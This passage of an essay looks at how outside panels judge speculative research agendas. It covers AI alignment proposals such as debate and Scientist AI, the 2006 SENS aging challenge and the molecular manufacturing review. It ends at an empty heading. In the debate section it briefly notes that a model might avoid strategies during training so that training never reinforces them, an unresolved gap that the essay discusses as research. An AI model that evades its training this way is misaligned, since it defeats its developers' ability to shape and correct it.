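# Outside expert panels on speculative research programs, and how AI alignment agendas could be reviewed

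## What it means to review a speculative research agenda

A research agenda is a connected set of problems and methods that its authors say will lead to a stated goal, such as a fusion power plant or a treatment for aging. It is larger than a single result or paper, and it needs money and people years before anyone can tell whether it works. So governments, funders and, once, a magazine have asked outsiders to assess such agendas.

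An outside panel is a group of reviewers who do not work on the agenda. Their charge is the written question or instruction they receive, and their verdict is what they conclude, including any split among them and any recommendation on funding. Such panels judged machine translation in the 1960s, cold fusion in 1989 and again in 2004, and a plan for repairing the damage of aging in 2006. Anyone who wants an independent opinion on AI safety research today is in much the same position as the people who convened those panels, and perhaps a worse one, because much of that research concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

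### Judging a result and judging a direction

Scientists usually review one another's papers by checking whether the claims in a finished manuscript are correct and well supported. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, asks its reviewers whether a submission is technically sound, whether analysis or experiments support its claims, and whether it is a complete piece of work or still in progress. A competent reviewer can answer most of these questions from the manuscript, because a gap in a proof or a missing control is already visible there.

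A research agenda is always work in progress, and its central claim is a forecast. DARPA, the US defense research agency, evaluates proposed programs using the *Heilmeier Catechism*, eight questions devised by George Heilmeier that cover a program's plans rather than the correctness of its results. Researchers must say what they are trying to do (using "absolutely no jargon"), what is new in their approach and why they expect it to succeed, what difference success would make, what the work will cost, and which mid-term and final "exams" would show whether it is succeeding.

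It helps to split the forecast into two questions. The relevance question is whether solving the agenda's problems would achieve its stated goal. The progress question is whether the work so far brings those problems closer to solution. An agenda can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a group could publish correct theorems for a decade about a model that leaves out whatever makes the real problem hard, while another group could pick the right problem and make no progress on it.

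A US National Academies committee made a similar distinction in *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999), which advised federal agencies on a law that required them to measure the results of their spending. The committee wanted peers from the field to judge the quality of research, and a mixed panel of the field's own scientists, experts from neighboring fields, and potential users of the results to judge its relevance. Quality isn't quite the same as progress, but the same reasoning applies, because the person best able to check a proof may have no special insight into whether anyone needs the theorem.

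NeurIPS has a "Concept & Feasibility" category for highly novel ideas too big to validate in one paper, though reviewers must still find the claims strongly supported. For theory papers, however, it advises reviewers to weigh a theorem's assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. That standard is fair for a theorem but poor for an agenda, because an assumption that everyone in a field makes can still be false of the system the field hopes to build.

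Philosophers of science describe the forward-looking judgment as one of pursuitworthiness, or whether research is worth pursuing. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, argues that the decision to pursue an experiment has its own principles, which concern how much scientists would learn, how likely the experiment is to succeed and how feasible it is. Lichtenstein, in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues that scientists who back rival programs often disagree much more about which theory will be best later, or which addresses the most significant questions, than about which is doing best now. The paper draws on cases from sixteenth-century astronomy and twentieth-century geology and biology. If Lichtenstein is right, two reviewers can accept every result an agenda has produced and, without misreading anything, still disagree about whether it is worth pursuing.

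### What an alignment agenda looks like

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Much of the difficulty comes from these more capable systems, because developers now train models partly on human judgments of their outputs, and this stops working once people cannot tell a good output from a bad one. An alignment agenda is a research agenda that aims to solve part of this problem. For example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes training AI systems by having two of them argue over an answer while a human judges, in the hope that honesty becomes the winning strategy. Another current agenda centers on "Scientist AI", a system meant to make honest predictions about the world without pursuing goals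 of its own. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from the nonprofit LawZero, announced a mathematical safety case for this system by a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to its *Research* page, LawZero expects the predictor to oversee AI systems that do act.

The debate agenda is unusually easy to take apart, because Buhl and colleagues wrote it as a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their setting is an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person roughly 5 to 15 days. The argument needs four claims:

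1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It does not become much less honest once the company puts it to work.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

Theorists have proved that if debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can get correct answers to an enormous class of problems, most of them far beyond what the judge could solve alone. A reviewer of that result only has to check the proof, but a reviewer of the agenda also has to assess whether debate works for real debaters, whose computing power is limited. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that this remains unclear, and experiments have not settled it. Debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far the benefit has not carried over to setups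 with little or no such gap.

Buhl and colleagues also point out a gap in their own sketch. A model might avoid certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, and nobody yet has a robust way to show that this isn't happening. They are optimistic about finding one, but they do not think anyone could currently make a strong alignment argument from the sketch. A panel that reported "important problems remain open" would be repeating what they had already said.

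A review also needs a precise statement of the agenda's goal. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that an AI system could follow people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, which are different targets. Großmann also warns against inferring misalignment from bad outcomes, because almost any harm can look "unintended" in hindsight unless someone specified the intention beforehand. Similarly, if nobody writes down what would count as reaching an agenda's goal, no later event can show that the panel was wrong. Großmann argues that no method can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended use, and that even aligned systems could do serious damage through their interactions with each other and with institutions. This is a pessimistic answer to the relevance question for the whole field, but Großmann allows that narrow, well-specified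 objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. The debate sketch, which involves one agent in one sandboxed setting, claims something closer to this narrower kind of objective.

### Why agendas are harder to judge

The most obvious obstacle to reviewing a speculative research agenda is that its results may take decades to appear. The National Academies committee gives the example of I. I. Rabi's research on molecular beams in the late 1930s and a method that Norman Ramsey invented in 1949, which together form the basis of atomic clocks and therefore of the Global Positioning System. Someone evaluating a single year of that early work would have found no hint of satellite navigation. The committee was fairly calm about this, because yearly evaluations would at least have shown that the research was excellent, and excellent research tends to be useful somewhere. That is reassuring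 for a government with hundreds of programs, which needs some of them to be useful in some way, but less so for someone assessing a single agenda whose proponents have promised a particular result. A plan for safe AI that doesn't make AI safe has failed, even if the research turns out to be useful for something else.

Alignment research may also face a deadline. Some critics, mentioned in the introduction to an interview with Bengio on the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, doubt how technically solid Scientist AI would be in practice. They also think it could arrive too late to matter, because leading AI systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. Lateness could be a decisive objection to the agenda, though it would be no reason for a journal to reject LawZero's mathematics, which will be as valid in ten years as it is now.

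A reviewer judging whether debate will produce honest AI needs some complexity theory, a practical sense of how training goes wrong, and a view about systems more capable than today's. Probably few people have all three, and many of them work on this agenda or a competing one. When the debate sketch came out in May 2025, the particular debate protocol behind it was still unpublished, so the people best placed to assess it were those who had devised it. Reviewers who cover more agendas have to examine each in less depth. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, was written by people who describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of it and who spent about two hours on each entry.

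The National Academies committee recommended balancing the most knowledgeable reviewers with the most independent ones, which implies that they are often different people. Rivals aren't independent either, since they compete for the same grants. Excluding an author's collaborators helps only somewhat, because people from the same school of thought tend to find the same arguments convincing even if they have never worked together.

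One way around the shortage is to divide an agenda into pieces that outsiders can assess. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute plans to use safety case sketches to find the gaps in promising agendas, and expects to restate many of those gaps as well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science. A complexity theorist with no stake in AI safety can judge a solution to one of these problems. But the small group with a stake in the answer would still have to judge whether the solved pieces add up to a safe system.

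Experienced people disagree even on much smaller judgments. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score proposals for empirical projects, then compared which proposals different researchers preferred. Estimated agreement was 53% before any discussion, when chance would give about 50%. It rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, counting only judgments in which they reported strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading a proposal the first time. An AI model wrote the proposals, and each described a single project, so the figures don't transfer directly to agendas, but there is no obvious reason to expect agendas to be easier to judge.

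### When a verdict tells readers something

Under these conditions, a panel can easily reach a verdict that sounds judicious and is even true, but that readers learn nothing from. A verdict is informative if the panel would probably have reached a different one had the agenda been better or worse.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. Call an agenda sound if it would reach its goal given a fair chance, and unsound otherwise. Then

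$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{agenda is sound})}{P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{agenda is unsound})}$$

Arbital's *Likelihood ratio* explains likelihood ratios with a murder example. If Professor Plum would have used a knife with 25% probability and Mrs. White with 5%, then finding a knife favors Plum over White as the killer by a factor of 5. To update, a reader multiplies their prior odds by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

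The following two cases use invented numbers. Suppose 10% of agendas of some kind are sound, so 100 out of 1,000 are sound and the other 900 are not.

In the first case, a panel of eminent scientists reads each agenda and calls it "speculative but not refuted" if it finds no fatal error. The panel gives this verdict to 90% of the sound agendas (90 of 100) and 80% of the unsound ones (720 of 900). Of the 810 agendas with the verdict, 90 are sound, or about 11%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so a reader who began at 10% learns very little from the verdict, even if the panel worked hard and made no mistakes.

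In the other case, the panel sets a test that sound agendas pass 80% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. Now 80 sound agendas and 90 unsound ones pass. The ratio of the pass rates is 8, and the chance that a passing agenda is sound is 80 out of 170, or about 47%. That is a large increase from 10%, but a passing agenda is still slightly more likely to be unsound, because unsound agendas were so much more common to begin with.

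It would take 18 verdicts of "speculative but not refuted" to shift a reader's view as far as one pass on the test, even if the 18 panels made their errors independently. Real panels read the same papers and often include former students of one another's members, so it would take more than 18.

The ratio also differs between verdicts, so a vague panel can still give a useful verdict. The eminent scientists rarely declare an agenda refuted, but that verdict is more informative than their usual mild one. They give it to 10 of the sound agendas and 180 of the unsound ones, so it lowers the chance that an agenda is sound from 10% to about 5%.

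In practice, readers don't get these percentages. Forensic science has the same problem, because a juror hears an examiner's opinion and has to decide how much weight to give it. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations of Forensic Expert Opinions* (2024) describes how recipients can work out their own likelihood ratio for an expert's opinion instead of deferring to the expert. It also shows that the answer depends heavily on validation data, such as how examiners performed on samples whose origin the testers knew. Research panels have almost no such data, because no one has had the same panel review a large number of agendas and then waited decades to see how they turned out.

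There are a small number of past reviews, including a few of programs whose outcomes are now known. The charge to the aging panel appears below in the magazine's words, as quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge*.

| Year | Subject | Who asked | Who judged | The question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1966 | Machine translation | US defense, intelligence and science agencies | A National Academy of Sciences committee | Does research on translation by computer deserve support? |
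| 1972–1973 | Early AI | UK Science Research Council | James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, alone | What has AI research achieved, and what are its prospects? |
| 1989 | Cold fusion | US Secretary of Energy | A panel of the department's Energy Research Advisory Board | Do the reported experiments show fusion, and what research should follow? |
| 1990 onward | Laser fusion | US Congress and Department of Energy | A succession of expert committees | Can a very large laser ignite a pellet of fusion fuel? |
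| 2004 | Cold fusion again | US Department of Energy | Eighteen reviewers | Has the evidence since 1989 changed the case? |
| 2005–2006 | SENS, a plan to repair the damage of aging | *Technology Review*, a magazine | Five scientists and technologists | Is the plan "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate"? |
| 2006 | Molecular manufacturing, or building products molecule by molecule | US Congress | A National Research Council committee | Is it technically feasible? |
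| 2016–2017 | Alignment research at MIRI, a nonprofit institute | Open Philanthropy, a funder | Outside academics and the funder's own advisers | How good is the work, and would it reduce the risks of AI? |
| 2021 onward | Joseph Carlsmith's report on catastrophic risk from AI | Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked | Invited reviewers | How probable is each premise of the argument? |

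## How the question shapes the verdict: the SENS Challenge on aging, 2005–2006

In the SENS Challenge, a magazine asked five judges to rule on arguments against a plan for defeating aging. The judges largely agreed with one another and gave their reasons, but people still disputed which side had won, in large part because of the question the magazine had chosen.

### A plan to repair the damage of aging

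Aubrey de Grey trained as a computer scientist and worked in the genetics department at the University of Cambridge. He called his plan Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. The body's normal workings cause damage that builds up over decades and eventually makes people ill. De Grey wanted to maintain the body by repairing this damage directly, without first working out everything about how it arises. He counted seven kinds of damage and proposed a remedy for each.

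| Damage | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Mutations that lead to cancer | Delete the genes that cells use to lengthen their telomeres (the caps on the ends of chromosomes), so that tumors can't keep growing |
| Mutations in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy and have a few genes of their own | Move those genes to the cell nucleus |
| Junk that builds up inside cells | Add enzymes from microbes that can digest it |
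| Amyloid, a kind of protein deposit | Clear it away |
| Chemical links that join proteins together | Break the links with drugs |
| Senescent cells, which have lost their function and release inflammatory signals | Remove them |
| Lost cells | Replace them using stem cells |

De Grey (2006), in *Modest and dramatic human life extension*, claimed that a full set of such treatments would probably cut the risk of dying from age-related causes to about the present risk of dying from bacterial infections. He expected to have every part working in mice within ten years, and perhaps in people ten years after that. He also thought early, imperfect treatments would keep people alive long enough to benefit from better ones, so that some people already born might live a thousand years.

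The plan reaches that goal only if the list of damage is nearly complete and nearly every remedy works. Gerontologists, the scientists who study aging, doubted both. In 2005, Warner and 27 colleagues published a statement, *Science fact and the SENS agenda*, in the journal EMBO Reports. senescence.info, a website about the biology of aging, quotes their conclusion that the agenda "commands no respect at all within the informed scientific community". The scientists pointed out that none of de Grey's proposals had extended lifespan even in simple organisms.

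According to the same site, only about 20% of drugs succeed in clinical trials, and SENS needs several new kinds of treatment to succeed together. Even if each of the seven remedies had an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven would work is less than 1%. This calculation is somewhat unfair to SENS, because researchers could try many drugs against each kind of damage, and a plan that fixed four of the seven might still do a lot of good, though much less than de Grey had promised.

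### How the Challenge came about

In February 2005, the MIT-affiliated magazine *Technology Review* ran a profile of de Grey and a column in which its editor, Jason Pontin, called him a troll. According to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*, Pontin later acknowledged that neither piece was an attempt to disprove de Grey's ideas. He promised readers that he would find a working gerontologist to try. Cynthia Kenyon, a prominent researcher, agreed to review SENS but withdrew within days, as the pro-longevity blog Fight Aging! reported in *Cynthia Kenyon Backs Out*.

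Pontin was puzzled that several biologists had criticized SENS to him in private but none would do so publicly. In the July 2005 announcement, which Fight Aging! reproduced, he suggested that either SENS was too silly to be worth a busy scientist's time or gerontologists were rejecting it without examining the details. A prize might show which was true. Any molecular biologist working on aging could submit an argument that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate", and would receive $20,000 if the argument convinced independent referees. The magazine put up half of the money, and the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had co-founded, put up the other half.

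Finding referees took months. In October 2005 Pontin had some responses to the challenge but still no panel, according to Fight Aging!'s *$20,000 SENS Challenge Update*. He announced five judges the following March:

- Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory
- Anita Goel, a physician and scientist who ran the company Nanobiosym
- Vikram Kumar, a pathologist who ran the company Dimagi
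- Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft
- Craig Venter, a biologist known for his part in sequencing the human genome

None of the judges specialized in aging, so the rules required critics, but not judges, to have published research in the field.

The magazine received five entries, and three met its terms. De Grey wrote a rebuttal to each, the entrants replied, and the judges read all of it. This procedure was better than that of many reviews of research plans, because both sides had to answer specific objections in writing and the magazine published the exchange for readers to check.

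### What the critics argued

Preston Estep, who ran a biotechnology company, wrote one entry, *Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan*, with Kaeberlein and seven other researchers. It began with the cancer remedy. Doctors would have to delete several genes from trillions of cells, and the best available methods were many orders of magnitude too unreliable for this even in a laboratory dish. The deletions might also do harm. Mice that lacked part of the machinery for lengthening telomeres developed more cancers of certain types and died younger once their telomeres had shortened to human length. The microbial enzymes might digest parts of the cell that it needs.

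For mitochondria, the team could point to a missed deadline. De Grey had bet the biochemist Bruce Ames that scientists would move the genes for all 13 mitochondrial proteins to the nucleus in cultured cells by October 2005. By mid-2006 nobody had reported doing it. The failure was small, but this was one of the few predictions de Grey had made that anyone could already check.

Estep and colleagues also thought the list of damage was too short. De Grey held that mutations in the cell nucleus matter to aging only if they cause cancer, but the researchers whose data he cited had themselves written that such mutations probably contribute to aging in other ways. The team also complained that the plan had no intermediate goals, which DARPA requires from its applicants as a "mid-term exam." If the treated mice died at the usual age, scientists would have learned little about what went wrong.

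A panel could have assessed each of these arguments, but the team used them to argue that SENS was pseudoscience. They supported this case with a checklist of 20 warning signs, such as an aggressive timeline, the use of popular media and a proposer who belittles opponents. The most important test, in their view, was that any claimed cure for aging was pseudoscience until someone had shown that it worked or had a well-supported model of how aging happens. By that test, any plan its author called a cure would have counted as pseudoscience in 2006, whether or not it was going to succeed.

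Bret Weinstein, then a doctoral student in biology, attacked the relevance of the whole list in *Stop Making SENS*. He declined to argue about the technical details because he thought they were too speculative for anyone to judge fairly. He argued that there has been little natural selection for brains that can store several centuries of memories, so repairing every cell in the brain would still leave a 500-year-old confused. He added that natural selection tends to make the body's systems fail at around the same time, so fixing one adds only a little extra life.

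Weinstein's brain argument depends on guesses about memory that were no better tested than SENS. It also applies mainly to the thousand-year lifespans. Someone who hoped for an extra 30 healthy years could accept most of his argument and still want the research done. The magazine's question didn't specify which goal the judges should consider.

### A verdict both sides could use

On July 11, 2006, the magazine announced that nobody had won. *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?*, a blog post by Crabsallover (2010), reproduces its account of the decision. The judges unanimously considered Estep's entry the most eloquent, but they found that no entry had met the criterion. They also thought de Grey had not defended SENS convincingly.

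Venter thought the critics had "not demonstrated that SENS is unworthy of discussion", but its proponents had "not made a compelling case for it". Brooks was harsher about the critics. "I have no confidence that they understand engineering," he wrote, and he thought some of their objections misjudged a legitimate engineering process. Myhrvold, who summarized the deliberations, placed SENS in a "middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas". He said he would personally be surprised if most of de Grey's claims turned out to be correct.

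The burden of proof decided this contest. It determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for an untested plan. The magazine had placed the burden on the critics, so SENS survived by default. If Pontin had instead offered de Grey $20,000 for a compelling case that SENS would work, Venter's sentence shows that he would have voted no. The same judges, with the same documents and opinions, could have ruled against de Grey instead of his critics.

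The bar for SENS was also very low. A brilliant plan would have cleared it, and so would a mediocre plan or one with a 2% chance of success, since people can sensibly debate an idea that will probably fail. In terms of likelihood ratios, "no winner" was nearly as probable if SENS was unsound as if it was sound. One reader of Fight Aging! saw the problem within days of the announcement, commenting that no sensible expert would accept such a high standard of proof, and that the magazine should simply commission an article. (Another reader replied that it had tried.)

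The judges then seem to have raised the critics' burden further. The magazine had asked whether SENS was unworthy of learned debate, but it reported that no entry had "disproved SENS", and Myhrvold wrote that Estep's team had not proved SENS false. This is a different standard, because an idea can be unworthy of debate even if nobody has disproved it. Estep wrote in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* that his team had never tried to show that SENS was demonstrably wrong, because this is extremely difficult with an untested plan.

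The question had some merit, however. Warner and colleagues had said that SENS commanded no respect at all among informed scientists, and it was reasonable to ask whether that dismissal was justified. De Grey made roughly this point in a newsletter that Fight Aging! reprinted as *Aubrey de Grey on the SENS Challenge Result*. He argued that if skeptical judges still thought SENS was a fit subject for discussion, then his most intemperate critics were wrong. The verdict does count against those critics, to the extent that one trusts the judges, but it is very little evidence of whether SENS would work, which is presumably what most readers wanted to know.

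The money made the result harder to interpret. Technology Review gave Estep's team its $10,000 anyway, and the team donated it to the American Federation for Aging Research. In Live Science's *One Quest for Immortality Not Quite Science, Experts Say*, Pontin described the payment as a gift for "a fair and sincere effort". David Gobel, the Methuselah Foundation's director, objected that the Challenge was win or lose and that Estep's team had lost. But he was pleased with the Challenge because it had made scientists state their criticisms openly. In the comments on Fight Aging!'s *On the SENS Challenge Result*, one person congratulated de Grey on winning, and another replied that the judges hadn't endorsed SENS and that the real experts had called it pseudoscience.

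Gobel had a point about getting criticism into the open. Before the prize, Pontin couldn't get a single gerontologist to criticize SENS in his magazine, and afterwards he had a detailed critique by nine researchers. The entries are also more useful than the verdict for assessing SENS today, because they contain claims about particular treatments.

The judges might have said more if they had been asked a different question. Chris Hibbert, whose analysis appears in Fight Aging!'s *Further Writing on the SENS Challenge Materials* (2006), suggested judging an engineering proposal by asking whether people know enough to get started, whether the cost estimate is reasonable, and whether there is reason to think no solution exists within the budget. Hibbert sided with the panel, but his questions would have been a harder test for SENS than the one the panel had to answer, because de Grey could have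 lost on any of them.

### Whether the judges could tell who was right

Estep's dissent also criticized the judges. He complained that the final panel included nobody with relevant expertise and that the judges had let false claims by de Grey pass without investigation. Venter and Kumar certainly knew biology, but none of the five judges had a background in aging research, and several of the disputes depended on what particular papers in that field had found.

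De Grey also thought the judges knew too little, though he drew the opposite conclusion. He thought that the detail of SENS made it feasible, and that people who studied it only briefly were therefore almost certain to doubt it. If he was right, their doubts are weak evidence against SENS, because they would have had them whether or not SENS was feasible. Estep and colleagues, however, reported that the more they learned about SENS, the less they accepted it. Each side was predicting what a longer review would conclude, but nobody carried one out.

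Readers can test Estep's complaint against one example he gave, epimutations, which change how active a gene is without changing the DNA itself. De Grey had left them off his list of damage. Female mammals keep one of the two X chromosomes in each cell mostly switched off, but genes on it can switch back on with age. A 2003 mouse study that Estep's team cited had measured this at several ages. De Grey replied that the data suggested a deceleration, and that no other publication the team cited had looked at three or more points in time.

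Estep answered that "not a word of it is true", but his own description of the figures partly supports de Grey. The activity of the silenced gene reached a plateau at the two oldest ages in mice with a particular mutation and a rearranged chromosome, much as de Grey had said. But in normal mice, which supplied most of the data, it rose at every age in both tissues studied. De Grey had apparently generalized from the smaller and less relevant part of the data.

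But Estep's rebuttal doesn't quite succeed either, because something can increase at every age and still decelerate, as a measurement does when it goes from 10 to 16 to 19. To settle the point, a judge would have to compare how fast the gene's activity rose between successive ages, and Estep reported only that it rose. He was right that the other publication, a study of human twins, covered many ages, though he conceded that most of the data in question came from two age groups.

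So Estep's complaint about the judges holds up better than his accusation against de Grey. Estep says this was the only part of de Grey's reply to his team that discussed specific data, and the judges' published summary doesn't mention it. Anyone comfortable with graphs could have compared the slopes, but judging whether the reactivated genes do any harm takes more expertise, and that was the question that mattered for de Grey's list.

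Later research has strengthened the case for taking this kind of change seriously. Hoelzl, Hasenbein and colleagues (2025), in *Aging promotes reactivation of the Barr body at distal chromosome regions*, found that as mice age, more genes on the silenced X chromosome become active in many organs. *Age-related erosion of X chromosome inactivation in human tissues* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of the same trend in women. Neither finding establishes that reactivation is a major cause of aging, but reactivation now looks like a widespread change that a supposedly complete list would have to include.

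### What became of the proposals

De Grey had hoped to have every part of SENS working in mice by roughly the mid-2010s, but this did not happen. Fight Aging!'s *In Essence All Aging Research Revolves Around the Science and Advocacy* (2017) counted only two characteristic SENS approaches that had entered mainstream research on a large scale, clearing senescent cells and clearing amyloid. Fight Aging! supports SENS, so its count is unlikely to be too low.

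The best evidence for the plan comes from work on senescent cells. Fight Aging!'s *Cellular Senescence as a Cause of Aging* quotes a review of experiments in which researchers removed these cells from mice. One strain lived no longer than usual, while others lived about 25% longer. The longer lifespans support the idea that repairing one kind of damage can extend life, and they count against Weinstein's view that single repairs would yield only marginal gains, although a 25% increase in mice is far short of a thousand-year human lifespan.

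Evidence from people has come more slowly. *Antiaging Strategies and Remedies*, a 2024 review, lists drugs that clear senescent cells among the treatments under study, but notes that most anti-aging research is still done in non-human systems. Estep and colleagues warned in 2006 that mice and humans may die of different kinds of damage, so a treatment that lengthens a mouse's life might do little for a person.

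It is also unclear how much credit SENS deserves for any of this. Fight Aging! argues that de Grey's advocacy helped turn the treatment of aging from a taboo into a respectable subject. But Estep and colleagues had already written in their entry that gerontologists were working on senescent cells and amyloid, the two approaches that later became mainstream. The entry's strongest technical objections were to three other remedies: deleting telomere genes, adding microbial enzymes and moving mitochondrial genes. The success of the two mainstream approaches therefore doesn't show that Estep's specific criticisms were wrong.

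The field has moved some way toward de Grey's aims. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (2025) compares his plan with a widely used later list of the biological processes behind aging, and treats both as prominent frameworks. But there is still a dispute about whether scientists know enough to begin, now with much more money involved. Gems, Okholm and Lemoine argue in *Inflated expectations* (2024) that aging research has shifted prematurely from understanding the biology to developing treatments. They describe a new Saudi-backed foundation that plans to spend around $1 billion a year on the field.

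The judges were right on the literal question. SENS was evidently not unworthy of learned debate, since researchers were still debating it in journals nearly two decades later. The verdict was otherwise of little use for predicting how SENS would fare. The judges didn't identify senescent cells as promising or the cancer remedy as far-fetched, and their finding that SENS was untested in 2006 would still be true whether every human trial failed or every one succeeded.

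Myhrvold came closest to making a forecast. He said that some of de Grey's claims paralleled existing research, and he predicted that further work in those areas would clarify the controversy. The work on senescent cells fits that description well, but he didn't say which areas he meant or what he expected researchers to find. If the magazine had asked each judge how likely each of the seven remedies was to extend the lives of mice by 2016, the answers might have been badly wrong, but readers could have scored them that year.

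## Judging a design that cannot yet be built: the 2006 review of molecular manufacturing

In 2006, the year the SENS Challenge ended, a US National Research Council committee reviewed designs for machines that nobody could yet build. The committee couldn't say whether the machines would work, but unlike the SENS judges, it named measurements that would help settle the question. Experimenters have recently begun to make some of these measurements.

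### Drexler's proposal and Smalley's objections

Chemists usually make things by mixing ingredients and letting molecules collide at random. Eric Drexler, who took a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology at MIT, proposed that machines could instead hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points, so that their position would determine which bonds form. He called this mechanosynthesis. In the factory he envisioned, the smallest devices would join molecules into parts. Conveyors would carry the parts to larger devices, which would assemble them into bigger parts and eventually into finished objects, including more factories. Drexler called the whole approach molecular manufacturing.

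He worked out the physics in a 1992 book, *Nanosystems*. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists the performance he claimed. Each device would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometers, roughly the width of a small atom, and perform more than a million operations a second. A factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours. If each operation added one carbon atom, a single device would need more than a trillion years to make a kilogram. The design therefore depends on quadrillions of devices working at once and very rarely making a mistake that matters.

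Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and a leading advocate of nanotechnology research, thought such machines were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented the two men's letters on the question. Smalley argued that controlling every atom in a reaction would take many tiny fingers, which would be too fat and too sticky for the job. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, because the atoms in a reactive molecule are held by their bonds to neighboring atoms. Smalley then argued that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction unless something like an enzyme guided it, and that known enzymes need water, in which nobody can make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that precise positioning would keep molecules away from the wrong partners, and that engineers could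 choose other reactants or another product if a reaction went wrong. Smalley had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

By this point the two men disagreed about how often a mechanically guided reaction gives the intended product, and for how many kinds of reaction. Both things are measurable, but neither man offered measurements. Drexler had calculations, and Smalley had a chemist's sense of how molecules usually behave. Drexler asked twice in his letters for an independent scientific review.

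### A question about something else

Two days after the letters appeared, a new nanotechnology law required a somewhat different review from the one Drexler wanted. The House of Representatives had asked for a study of "molecular manufacturing". According to Drexler's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2010), a blog post about the review, a business association then successfully lobbied the Senate to replace the phrase. The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* gives the final charge as determining the technical feasibility of "molecular self-assembly" for making materials and devices. Adam Keiper, writing in The New Atlantis, wanted the government to reinstate the original study and settle the matter.

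In self-assembly, molecules move randomly until they stick together in a stable arrangement. The shapes of the molecules determine what forms, whereas in Drexler's factory a computer program would. *Molecular Self-Assembly* (National Research Council, 2006), the committee's chapter on this part of its charge, explained that manufacturers already used self-assembly to make membranes and simple medical sensors. So the answer to the literal question was yes, but it had almost no bearing on the dispute between Drexler and Smalley.

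The committee held a workshop in Washington in February 2005. Drexler spoke, as did his ally Ralph Merkle and experimenters such as Don Eigler of IBM, who worked on moving single atoms, and Ned Seeman, who built structures from DNA. Smalley is not on the list of participants. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2*, one speaker, David Berube, guessed that molecular manufacturing was at least 50 years away. After further discussion, the committee widened its question to include systems that could build complex, many-part products with molecular precision, which was a good decision because the narrow question hardly needed a committee.

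But the committee's main task was to review the whole federal nanotechnology program, which was spending about $1.1 billion a year. Its 23 members included business executives, lawyers and an economist as well as physicists and chemists. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the full report, is 200 pages long, and only about four pages deal with Drexler's kind of manufacturing.

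Both camps had some access to the process. Peter Diamandis, a committee member, was on the board of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded. The draft's reviewers included George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist whose opinion Britain's Royal Society had cited when it dismissed molecular manufacturing in 2004. Drexler later described pressure first to prevent the study and then to make its conclusion negative (Beckstead 2014, *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014*).

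### How errors add up

The committee doubted that simple self-assembly could make very complex products, because the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. Suppose a product has *n* parts, each part has an independent probability *p* of ending up in the wrong place, and one misplaced part ruins the product. The yield, or the share of products with no errors, is then

$$\text{yield} = (1-p)^n$$

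The committee made this argument without numbers, so the figures here are only illustrative. If one part in a million goes wrong, a product with 100,000 parts comes out right about 90% of the time. With a million parts the yield falls to about 37%, and with ten million it falls to about 0.005%, or one product in 22,000.

Simple self-assembly has no good way to avoid errors, because the random thermal motion that brings the parts together also causes the errors. Cooling the mixture reduces them but soon makes assembly too slow. Using a few very distinct kinds of part also helps, though it limits what anyone can build.

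A manufacturer who can check the work partway through can get a much higher yield. Suppose the ten million parts go into 10,000 modules of 1,000 parts each. About 99.9% of the modules come out right, and the manufacturer tests them all and throws away the bad ones. Joining 10,000 good modules, again with a one-in-a-million chance of error each time, succeeds about 99% of the time. Testing the modules has raised the yield from 0.005% to 99% without making any individual step more accurate. Even if the test misses one bad module in a hundred, the yield is about 90%.

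So the calculation counts against simple self-assembly, but not against processes that correct errors. The committee pointed out that living cells and ordinary factories restrict how parts can move, sort good components from bad ones, and build in stages. Drexler intended his factory to do similar things, and to have spare components so that a few failures wouldn't matter. It is unclear whether the factory could do these things. It would need to recognize a bad module a few nanometers across quickly enough not to hold up production, and Smalley had already asked Drexler how his machines would detect and correct errors.

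### What the committee concluded

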